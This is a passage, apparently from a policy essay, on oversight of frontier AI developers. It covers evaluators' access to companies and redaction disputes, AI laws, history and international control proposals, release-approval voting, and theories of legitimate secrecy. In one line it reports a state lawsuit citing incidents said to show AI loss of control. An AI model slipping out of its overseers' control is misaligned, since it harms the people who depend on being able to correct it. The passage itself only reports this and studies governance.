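OpenAI answered that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but he agreed that they had far less access than an employee. He also noted that none of the four evaluators would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is one of the tasks Anthropic promised to give Faculty.

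METR's terms at Anthropic are the best of the six for honest reporting. METR accepted a narrower task at OpenAI a month later, so the difference came from what each company would allow.

### What the law adds

Each of these arrangements depends on an agreement the company chose to sign. A reader commenting online on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted AI companies to give a neutral body the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. The reader thought that if companies would not do this voluntarily, lawmakers should consider requiring it after serious incidents. Existing laws mostly regulate what developers themselves must publish or report.

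California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report. The report must describe how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law gives evaluators no right to enter a company or publish their findings. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

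Under the law, no one automatically receives that text. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal models, but the full documents stay with the company unless an investigator or a court obtains them. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office. Goyal and colleagues note that the law limits these to a narrow set of events involving death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the Hugging Face break-in did not count.

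ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can make more records public than SB 53 does, because the state can demand internal documents and a judge decides which stay sealed. But lawsuits are slow and begin only after something has gone wrong.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to show their safety plans on request to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, with only the redactions that federal law requires. Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. The original rule was better designed for disputes over redaction, because an official could have compared the public version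 of a plan with the less redacted one without suing.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a similar approach. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give the European AI Office their safety frameworks and their reports on the riskiest models, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They also publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information from them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both this code and the California law, so European officials may read passages about an American model that Californians can't.

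The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would license private verifiers to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. The bill was still a proposal in August, when Freedman and Hadfield (2026) compared these verifiers to financial auditors in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* and hoped that insurers would come to rely on them. A government licence would make verifiers less dependent on a company's goodwill, but the auditing model has limits, since companies usually pay their own auditors. Freedman and Hadfield do not explain who would receive a verifier's full findings or who would settle a dispute over redactions.

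### A procedure for redactions

Companies and evaluators could put together a better procedure largely from terms they already use:

1. Before work starts, both sides publish the scope, dates and access, along with a complete list of permitted reasons for redaction. Customer data, legal advice and details that would help an attacker belong on the list. An unfavourable finding does not.
2. The evaluator writes a full draft and leaves a copy with an agreed custodian before the company reads it. The company can then point out errors in writing.
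3. The company has two weeks to mark each passage it wants to remove and give a reason from the list. If it misses the deadline, the evaluator may publish.
4. If the evaluator objects to a redaction, an independent reviewer with security expertise decides.
5. The public version marks each redaction, gives the reason, explains whether it affects the conclusions and records any remaining disagreement.
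6. A regulator receives the full version. The custodian checks once a year whether the company can release any of the withheld passages.

People have already tried parts of this. METR has read unredacted versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports and published its opinion of the redactions. In October 2025 it found them justified on balance and accurately marked. In March 2026 it assessed another set by stated criteria, including their scope and the reasons Anthropic gave. An opinion article in the Financial Express proposed the independent reviewer. The custodian's copy is a response to the Hugging Face report, whose authors changed its emphasis and tone after they heard from OpenAI. If a custodian held an earlier draft, a third party could check the effect of such changes.

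Trade secrets are the hardest item to define on the list of what a company may remove. A company will want the term to cover how its models are designed and trained, but a broad enough clause would let it remove the explanation for almost any failure. The reviewer would have to judge each case, and most people who understand frontier models well enough to do so have worked for the companies or hope to. Even if the company and the evaluator pay the reviewer jointly, the company can still refuse to reappoint the reviewer.

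The full version also needs a safe recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre reports informally to the White House, and the NSA might want to use any hacking technique described in a report. Each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

A company can avoid the whole procedure by never giving the evaluator the evidence. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in the part of its February 2026 risk report that METR criticised. But that part relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including a survey of Anthropic's employees, and METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Evaluators could partly solve the problem by publishing a list of what they asked for and did not get.

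The procedure would not remove evaluators' fear of not being invited back, which affected the Hugging Face report more subtly than any redaction. A developer could reduce that fear by agreeing in advance to let the same evaluator investigate every serious incident for several years, whatever it publishes.

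## Proposals for control by several governments

Outside evaluators work on terms the AI company accepts, and the laws that bind the company come mostly from its own government. Other countries have little say, although a dangerous release could harm their citizens just as much. Governments faced the same problem with the atomic bomb in 1946, when the United States, the only country that had the bomb, proposed handing the technology to an international body.

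### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to study how the world could control atomic energy. Five consultants did most of the work. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the group, and Robert Oppenheimer was its only nuclear physicist.

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious plan, in which countries promise not to build bombs and inspectors check that they keep their word. Mining uranium and making nuclear fuel involve much the same steps whether the owner wants electricity or a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge the owner's intentions. One type of enrichment plant alone would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to keep track of scientists as well as uranium. Able people would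 not want such a job, and inspectors who did no research would fall behind and could miss a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The Spectator (1946) agreed that inspectors "would not always know what to look for".

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do safer work under licence, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine. A uranium mine run by anyone other than the Authority would be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

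The Authority could not defend its plants against the countries where they stood. The consultants therefore wanted to spread the plants around the world, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would gain no lead over other governments.

The United States would give up its secrets gradually, in an order that Acheson's committee outlined:

1. During the negotiations, it would tell other governments enough to judge whether the plan could work.
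2. When the Authority came into being, it would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge.
3. When the Authority was ready to run factories, it would get the industrial know-how.
4. Bomb designs would come last, when the Authority took over research on explosives.

The committee thought the first step might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. It accepted that risk because other governments could not agree to a plan they did not understand.

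Some of the technical assumptions turned out to be wrong. The consultants thought the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel, contaminating it so that it would still work in a reactor but be very hard to use in a bomb. A 1972 study published by the U.S. Congress noted that nobody had demonstrated this in practice, and that prospectors had since found uranium in unexpected places. The consultants had wanted the Authority to do its own research partly because they expected the boundary between safe and dangerous work to change.

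### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority but made important changes.

Baruch wanted punishment for violations to be as "immediate and certain" as possible, and he wanted no country to be able to block it with a Security Council veto. This went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). He thought there would be little time for debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months.

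He also softened the Authority's ownership of mines to "dominion", which could mean various kinds of control. Mining executives had lobbied him against international ownership. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working and the penalties were in place, and he gave no date for this.

The dispute over the veto probably mattered less than Baruch thought. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* observed that a government willing to commit a major violation would probably refuse punishment, regardless of any treaty it had signed. Punishing a great power against its will could have meant war, with or without a veto.

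### The Soviet objections

Five days after Baruch's speech, Gromyko (1946) proposed the Soviet alternative in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, then set up international controls.

Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory to inspectors and give up control of its uranium while the United States still had the bomb.

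Gromyko also called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", because it would let foreigners interfere in a country's economy. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he accepted that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators but insisted on keeping the veto there. The Soviet Union later offered periodic inspections of declared sites but proposed almost nothing for secret sites, which were the main worry.

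Baruch refused to amend his plan and wanted a quick vote. On 31 December the commission adopted a report based largely on his proposals by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Truman Library (1947)). The Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. Talks continued until 1949, but the Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947".

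A more patient negotiator might have made slightly more progress. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

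American officials who expected their monopoly on the bomb to last for decades had much less reason to hurry into an agreement that would end it. General Groves thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Two scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, estimated three to four years, and it took four.

### CERN, the IAEA and the OPCW

Governments have since created institutions that do parts of the Authority's job. CERN, founded in 1954, is a physics laboratory near Geneva. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has enforced the ban on chemical weapons since 1997.

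| | CERN | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it owns | Particle accelerators and laboratories | Laboratories and a small reserve of reactor fuel | A laboratory and inspection equipment |
| What it sees | Its own research | Nuclear material and sites that countries declare, and some others | Declared chemical sites, and in principle any site in a member country |
| What it publishes | Its scientific results | General conclusions about each country, but not confidential data | Summaries, but not confidential data |
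| Who can block it | A majority of its member countries | A country that refuses access; the Security Council's permanent members can veto penalties | Three-quarters of its council can stop a challenge inspection |

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* provides that the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. These terms helped countries that had recently been at war work together. CERN can be this open because its members don't expect its discoveries to be dangerous. The convention has no rules for handling results that should be withheld.

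The IAEA is closer to the system that Lilienthal's consultants rejected, since countries own the plants and the agency inspects them. It has to protect the industrial secrets its inspectors learn, which makes governments more willing to let them in, but the public sees little of the evidence as a result. The five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they offer. The agency's board of 35 governments can report a violation to the Security Council, where the permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

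After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site that the IAEA had regularly visited. The consultants had predicted this kind of failure. Since 1997 many countries have accepted wider inspections, but a government can still withdraw its cooperation, as North Korea did. However, the consultants were too pessimistic about the value of inspection. The IAEA has recruited competent inspectors for decades, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Alliances and export controls also helped keep that number low.

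The OPCW has the strongest formal right of access. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, which is not allowed to refuse. The organisation's council of 41 governments can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within twelve hours. The inspected country can cover equipment and papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Confidentiality rules limit who may read what the inspectors bring back.

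No member had requested such an inspection by 2025, even though several had accused others of cheating. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The threat of inspection may still have discouraged some cheating, but nobody has tested whether a powerful country would let the inspectors in.

### Four designs for AI

Most proposals for international control of AI borrow from one of these institutions. The proposals differ mainly in whether the international body builds the most advanced models or only checks those that others build.

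| Design | Members | Voting | Release | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, a laboratory with exclusive rights | Countries that agree to ban such work elsewhere | Not worked out in detail | The laboratory decides, and members share the benefits | Countries may not accept or obey the ban |
| An open "CERN for AI" | European countries and partners in most versions | One vote per country, if it copies CERN | Publication by default | Publishing could spread dangerous abilities |
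| An inspectorate | At least the countries with leading developers | Probably a board of governments, as at the IAEA | Developers decide, within limits that inspectors enforce | Inspectors could fall behind or be refused entry |
| A shared company modelled on Intelsat | A small group of democracies at first | By ownership share, with 52% for the United States | The project controls its models, with safeguards divided among members | One country dominates, and rivals stay outside |

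Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced systems, while companies could continue to work on narrower ones. The proposal applies the model of the Atomic Development Authority to AI, and it has the same appeal because any large training project outside MAGIC would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

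By design, the proposal does not cover how to get countries to agree to the ban or how to enforce it, the questions Baruch failed to resolve. A single laboratory would also have no outside competitors who might notice its mistakes. If its security were bad, a thief could steal the world's most dangerous models from one place.

Supporters of a CERN for AI usually have a different worry, that a few American companies control the field. They want public money and shared computers so that university researchers can study advanced models too. An open laboratory would be good for checking the companies' claims. But if it built frontier models, CERN's rule of publishing everything would require it to release the weights, and nobody could take them back. Some later versions of the proposal would keep dangerous work closed, but the laboratory would then need a rule for deciding what to release, which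 CERN's example does not provide.

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an international authority like the IAEA that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict their release. Its inspectors would need something physical to count, as the IAEA's inspectors count uranium. Computer chips are the best candidate, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them in buildings that use a lot of electricity. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would track chips and limit the size of training runs.

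Limits on chips would control AI less effectively than limits on uranium control nuclear weapons. Ordinary businesses use the same chips, and better methods let developers get the same results with fewer chips, so a fixed limit would gradually stop catching dangerous models. Anyone who steals a trained model's weights can also run it with far fewer chips than it took to train. Inspectors would need to do enough research of their own to keep adjusting the limit, as Lilienthal's consultants argued. Evaluators embedded in AI companies partly meet this need, but they can work there only if the company invites them.

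### The Intelsat model

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model for governing AGI than a physics laboratory or a weapons project, because people will use AGI mostly for business. Intelsat was an international organisation, founded in 1964, that owned and ran a network of communications satellites. Countries invested in it and voted roughly in proportion to their shares.

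The philosopher William MacAskill turned this into a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He thinks most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI and making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and divide control of its computers and model weights among themselves. The United States would have 52% of the votes, partly because it would be unlikely to join a project it could not lead.

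With 52% of the votes, the United States could win any simple majority vote alone. If important decisions needed two-thirds, it would need another 15% from its partners, but it could still block anything. Intelsat had the same problem because its American member began with about 61% of the votes. Its founders therefore required important decisions to have at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, which gave the smaller members real influence. A similar rule for releasing a model would protect better against one government acting alone than a promise to consult.

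Members' votes matter only if members can enforce them. If the computers are in the United States, an American government could seize them. Dividing control over the weights is meant to prevent this. Lilienthal's consultants feared that a country might seize an atomic plant in the same way, so they wanted to spread the Authority's plants across countries.

A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop a multinational project's technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the idea unworkable. Every member adds people who could leak or steal the weights. One reply is that members could use a model without holding a complete copy of it, which is easier with AI than with a bomb design. China would be a bigger difficulty if it stayed out. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own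 satellite network in 1971, which did little harm, but a rival AGI project would defeat the purpose of a monopoly.

A looser alternative would leave AGI with ordinary companies but let investors from many countries buy shares, and treaties would protect those investors from expropriation. This would need far less agreement between governments. But shareholders are mainly interested in profits, and people in countries too poor to invest would have no vote on what a company releases.

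### Diplomacy in 2025 and 2026

Governments have agreed mostly to discuss and study AI. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. The following month the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses published evidence but has no right to enter a laboratory or delay a release.

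The United States was wary even of this, and in September 2025 a White House official told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States, which has most of the leading developers, now objects to interference, as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

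In February 2025 the European Commission used the CERN label more loosely, comparing its plan for large AI computing centres to a "CERN for AI". The centres would give European researchers and companies more computing power, but would not give European governments any control over what American or Chinese companies release.

### Approval by five bodies

Any of these designs would need a rule for deciding whether to release a model or a finding. Suppose five bodies in different countries examine each proposed release. Each of them wrongly approves a harmful release 10% of the time and wrongly refuses a safe one 20% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. If a release needs at least k approvals, the chance that a harmful one passes is

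Σ C(5, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(5−i), added up from i = k to i = 5.

C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i bodies out of five. For a safe release, each body approves 80% of the time, so 0.8 replaces 0.1 and 0.2 replaces 0.9.

| Approvals needed | Harmful release passes | Safe release blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

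When one approval is enough, a single member's misjudgment can allow a harmful release, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Requiring all five approvals almost eliminates harmful releases but also blocks two-thirds of the safe ones, including repairs and warnings that people need.

Requiring three approvals looks like a sensible compromise, but the best number depends on how bad a harmful release would be. If five of every 100 proposed releases are harmful, requiring a fourth approval would block about 19 more of the safe ones and about 0.04 more of the harmful ones. That is worth doing only if a harmful release is at least 480 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Releasing a method of making a pandemic virus might be that bad, but releasing details of most software flaws would hardly be.

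These figures depend heavily on the bodies judging independently. If all five rely on the developer's test report, they make the same mistakes, like the ten laboratories that shared one risk assessment, and no voting rule helps. If they share a judgement in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, a harmful release passes about 5% of the time even when all five must approve, which is about 5,000 times the figure in the table. Adding more bodies barely lowers this rate, because the shared mistakes remain.

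Political pressure does similar damage. If a powerful government can make two of the five bodies approve anything it wants, a release that requires three approvals needs only one from the other three bodies, and the chance that a harmful release passes rises from 0.9% to 27%. If one body always refuses for political reasons, it blocks every release when approval must be unanimous, which is why Baruch objected to the veto. When three approvals are enough, that body raises the share of safe releases blocked from 6% to only 18%.

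The five bodies could protect their independence by running separate tests, using different experts and recording their votes before they see each other's. But each body needs access to the secret to run its own tests. If each has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%. If the secret is a written method of attack, that risk could be worse than the risk of a wrong decision, which the bodies were set up to prevent. If it is an AI model, the developer can reduce the risk by letting all five bodies test it on guarded computers, so that none of them takes away a copy.

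## Whether secret decisions can be legitimate and accountable

The public can't properly judge a decision without knowing the reasons for it, but publishing the reasons may cause the harm that secrecy is meant to prevent. Even if five bodies in different countries voted on every dangerous release, citizens would still have to trust their judgement about something citizens could not read.

*On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (Sagar, 2007) describes how secrecy weakens the usual checks on a government. Officials can say that secret evidence supports a controversial policy, and their critics can't examine that evidence. Citizens could refuse to believe any such claim, but they allowed the government to keep secrets because they accepted that some information has to stay secret.

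### What secrecy removes

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens defines accountability in three stages. An actor explains what it did and why to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may then face consequences.

Someone must be able to impose consequences, or the actor is merely providing information. That doesn't have to be the forum. Often an ombudsman can only expose a failure, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

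Secrecy removes the first stage for outsiders, and the other two then fail because people can't question or punish conduct they don't know about. All three stages can still work for a small forum that knows the secret. For example, a company that explains a secret decision to its board is accountable to the board, but not to the strangers whom a mistake would hurt.

Bovens's definition also excludes some practices that institutions call accountability. Publishing a report is not enough, because no particular body has to read it and question the institution. Consulting people beforehand doesn't count either, since accountability covers only what an actor has already done. This is a serious limit when a decision is irreversible. A forum can punish someone for publishing a weapon design, but it can't take the design back. Accountability helps in such cases mainly because people who expect questions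 later tend to be more careful.

### Who has to justify a secret

In *Secrets* (1983), the philosopher Sissela Bok argued that private people may normally keep their own affairs secret without giving a reason, but that this presumption weakens as the secret-keeper gains power over others. A government therefore has to justify its secrets, even when citizens give no reason for wanting to know them. By the same reasoning, an AI company owes the public a better justification for its secrecy as its models become more dangerous, even though it is a private business.

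The burden of proof determines what happens when neither side can prove its case. If the holder has to justify secrecy, as Bok's principle requires, and can't, it should publish. But the principle has little effect if the holder also judges whether its own reasons are good enough.

Elected governments have a further argument. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) argues that the principles behind the public's right to government information also limit that right. People disagree about how much information citizens need, so an elected legislature has to decide, and its decision also determines what officials may withhold. On this view, a secret decision can be legitimate because citizens authorised the people who made it, even if they would have disliked the decision.

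Sagar accepts that officials can have this kind of indirect authorisation, but points out that having it doesn't show how they use their power. An AI company can't rely on the argument, since no electorate gave its directors the authority to decide which dangers the public hears about. Trade secret law lets the company keep its methods from rivals, which is a much narrower permission. A legislature could give companies the broader authority and set limits on it.

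### Public rules for keeping secrets

The political theorist Dennis Thompson proposed that officials make the rules for secrecy public even when the secrets are not. *Peoples Right to Know and State Secrecy* gives his phrase for this, "second order publicity about first order secrecy". Thompson and Amy Gutmann argued in a 1996 book that a government may conceal the details of a policy but not the policy itself or the fact that it is concealing the details. Citizens could then decide in advance whether they approve of the policy and review the details afterwards. For example, a town can debate whether its police should use unmarked cars without learning which cars they are.

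Sagar objects that even general reasons can give a secret away. Sometimes officials will neither confirm nor deny that a programme exists, because either answer would help an adversary. Since officials also judge how much harm an explanation would do, they can refuse to give one or offer reasons too vague to be useful. Sagar cited the American intelligence budget. For half a century, officials had resisted releasing even the most general information about it, saying this would endanger sources and methods.

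This example is outdated. Congress had overturned the long-standing barriers to disclosing the budget by 2014, as Aftergood (2014) pointed out in his review of Sagar's book *Secrets and Leaks*. A legislature can therefore sometimes force officials to publish what they had insisted was too dangerous to disclose.

Public criteria don't limit secrecy if they are too broad to exclude anything. If a company may withhold whatever raises "safety concerns", an outsider can't name any result the company would have to publish. Good criteria also list unacceptable reasons for secrecy, such as embarrassment and fear of lawsuits, which led the AEC to conceal its radiation experiments. The White House's framework for reviewing AI models fails Thompson's test because its rules are secret.

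### Secrets that nobody suspects

Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, calls an agency's photographs of prisoner abuse a shallow secret if people know the photographs exist but not what they show, and a deep secret if people have no idea they exist. Most secrets are somewhere between these extremes. Their depth depends on how many people know of them, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they find out.

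Pozen, who takes the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, argues that deep secrets are much harder to justify. People who know that a secret exists can sue to have it disclosed, campaign about it or vote against the officials who keep it. They can't do any of this about a deep secret, because they don't know it exists. A request under the US Freedom of Information Act must describe the records it seeks, and a lawsuit needs a specific complaint. These laws may encourage officials to hide a record's existence, because people won't request a record they don't suspect exists.

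Pozen proposes making deep secrets shallower without revealing their contents. When officials can't tell the public, they should tell another branch of government. If that is impossible, they should tell another agency, or at least more people in their own. They should also disclose the types of action they take, their reasons and their legal authority. Swedish agencies keep a register of their official documents, so people can find out that a document exists even if they can't read it.

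With dangerous technology, just knowing that a result exists can help a rival, as it did after Hiroshima. This is a good reason to hide a result's existence while a repair is under way, but a weak reason to hide how many results an institution withholds each year. An annual count reveals little when there are dozens of cases, but much more when one case follows years of zeros. The institution might then give the count only to an outside reviewer until the danger has passed.

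### Overseers who need the holder's help

A legislature or court can examine secrets on the public's behalf, but it usually depends on the executive for the information. Most members of the US Senate's intelligence committee learned of a warrantless wiretapping programme only after the news media revealed it. American judges can inspect classified records but usually defer to officials' predictions of harm, because they think the officials know more.

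Sagar argues that full access would not solve the problem. An ordinary politician who discovers an abuse can tell voters, but one with a security clearance has to persuade the rest of the committee. Its members may protect the president if most of them belong to his party, or use what they learn against him if most belong to the other party. Citizens can't tell whether either has happened. An independent regulator would have the same problem, because it too would make its judgements in secret.

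Aftergood, who directs a project on government secrecy, thinks Sagar gives up on reform too quickly. He cites the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a body of officials who hear appeals against classification. Although the panel belongs to the same executive branch as the agencies, it completely overturned their decisions in 27% of the cases it reviewed from 1996 to 2012 and partly overturned them in another 41%.

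These figures are good evidence that a second group of officials will often disagree with the first about what needs to stay secret. But most such appeals come from people who already know of a document and want it badly enough to persist, so the cases are not typical of all secrets. Sagar may be too pessimistic about shallow secrets, but the figures are not evidence against his view of deep ones, because the panel can't help people who don't know there is something to ask for.

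Outside reviewers at AI companies have a similar weakness, since companies can control both their access and what they publish. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, suggest asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". They want companies to pay into a common fund, run by an independent body, so no reviewer depends on one company for a salary. They also warn that a power can become ineffective if nobody uses it. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

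A cleared reviewer could give the public some information without revealing the secret. It could choose which files to read, publish how many times it disagreed with the holder, and publicly object to a particular decision even if it can't explain why. An unexplained objection gives little information, but a legislature could use it to decide where to ask questions.

### Leaks as the last check

Leaks get around the executive's control of information. Sagar pointed out in 2007 that Americans had learned of warrantless surveillance, secret renditions and harsh interrogations from newspapers, and that formal oversight had uncovered none of them. Yet a government can't simply legalise leaking, because officials could then reveal anything their colleagues had lawfully classified. Readers also usually can't check an anonymous source, and nobody elected the officials who leak or the reporters who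 publish.

In his 2013 book, Sagar concluded that an official can still be morally justified in breaking the law to disclose secrets. According to Aftergood, Sagar set five conditions. The disclosure must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, not threaten public safety disproportionately, and be as limited as possible. The leaker must also act openly, though Sagar accepts anonymous leaks that reveal gross wrongdoing. Aftergood thought Edward Snowden had met most if not all of these conditions, but noted that people still disputed whether his leaks were too dangerous or too broad.

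The conditions about safety and scope matter most when the secret is a dangerous method. An employee can reveal that a company hid an accident without revealing how to cause another. It is harder to show that a company was wrong to call a method dangerous, because the best evidence may be the method itself. Leaks are therefore a better check on concealed wrongdoing than on excessive caution.

### How people respond to secrecy

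Secrecy can make information more persuasive. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) reported three experiments in *The Secrecy Heuristic*. In the first, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information. In the second, people judged documents attributed to the State Department and the National Security Council to be of higher quality when the researchers presented them as secret. In the third, people judged a decision more favorably when it was based on secret information.

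This makes the problem of suppressed evidence worse, because people may trust information more than it deserves when they are told it is secret. But the participants could read the supposedly secret documents, which citizens normally can't. They also had little personal stake in the foreign policy questions they were judging. People who think an institution has lied to them before might react very differently.

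Openness doesn't always increase trust either. *Do We Really Want to Know?* (2011), by the Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht, reports two experiments on how a health service sets priorities. Showing people more of the process did not make them accept the decisions more readily, and it tended to reduce their general trust in health care, perhaps because it reminded them that the service can't afford to treat everyone.

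In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), de Fine Licht and three colleagues gave participants short scenarios about representatives making decisions in schools. People accepted a procedure more readily when it was open, but a careful explanation after a closed meeting could have much the same effect. Open meetings worked better than such explanations only when the discussion came close to an ideal of reasoned debate. This is encouraging for institutions that can't hold open meetings, but the stakes in the scenarios were far lower than in a decision about a weapon, and a school can usually give its real reasons in full.

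All these studies measured people's opinions of information, decisions or institutions. People can accept a bad decision because it is explained well, and they may lose trust after a disclosure because they have learned something true. Public approval is therefore weak evidence that a secret decision was legitimate, especially if secrecy makes a decision look better informed.

### Registers and named decision owners

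Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies, and governments that use their systems, record important decisions before acting on them. Each record would identify the person who decided, who supplied the evidence and who objected, and would show whether anyone could still reverse the decision. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. A company could withhold parts of the summary only for a stated reason and period. A government could classify a record's contents but not its existence.

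The proposal covers decisions such as training or releasing a model, but the same kind of register would work for decisions to withhold a result. An entry might look like this invented example.

| Entry | What the public sees | What the supervisor also sees |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld item | A method of attacking a common type of software | The method and the products affected |
| Reason | Makers have not finished the repair | Evidence of the danger and progress on the repair |
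| Decision owner | A named executive | Everything the executive read before deciding |
| Objections | One, answered in writing | The objection, the reply and the objector's name |
| Next review | 1 June 2027 | What would justify publication before then |

A company could keep its worst decisions out of the register. A supervisor who checks only the entries would not notice, so supervisors should start from the company's project records and look for the matching entries. If one withheld result in ten is missing from the register, a random check of 30 withheld results has a 96% chance of finding at least one gap. If only one in a hundred is missing, the chance falls to 26%, so a company could still hide a rare but important decision.

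Naming a decision owner prevents everyone from blaming a committee, but it achieves nothing unless that person has real authority and can face consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers of any serious failure to ask whether the owner considered the evidence and answered the warnings, since a reasonable decision can still turn out badly. Owners judged only by outcomes will protect themselves, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. With dangerous knowledge, this pressure favours secrecy, because everyone can see the harm when a published method is misused, but hardly anyone notices when keeping a method secret prevents a defence from being developed.

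Recording dissent helps only if people can object before the decision and without risking their careers. Under the proposal, someone whose pay doesn't depend on the outcome would raise the objections, and only the supervisor would see the objectors' names. A company could still add a few weak objections afterwards to make the record look balanced. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore think the most informative figure is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge.

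According to one proposal, an AI company could start publishing records of how it makes decisions without waiting for its competitors, because the records would not describe what its models can do. This is plausible for most entries, though an entry about an unusual discovery might also reveal what a model can do. The proposal draws on practices from banking, aviation and other fields, but acknowledges that the theory behind it does not prove that it will work for AI.

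### Expiry dates and later publication

An expiry date forces an institution to justify a secret again after a fixed time. The date becomes meaningless if the person who made the original decision can renew the secret just by signing, or if nobody ever refuses a renewal. A different person should decide each time and give a new reason. The supervisor could publish how many secrets expired and how many the institution renewed.

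The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that publishing a secret would eventually stop being harmful, while the public would always benefit from knowing it. He made an exception for defence and foreign relations, where he could see no natural time limit. Sagar adds that officials still choose when to release a secret, and that a later government may have its own reasons to wait. In 2001, for example, shortly before Ronald Reagan's papers were due for release, President George W. Bush gave sitting presidents the power to withhold their predecessors' papers.

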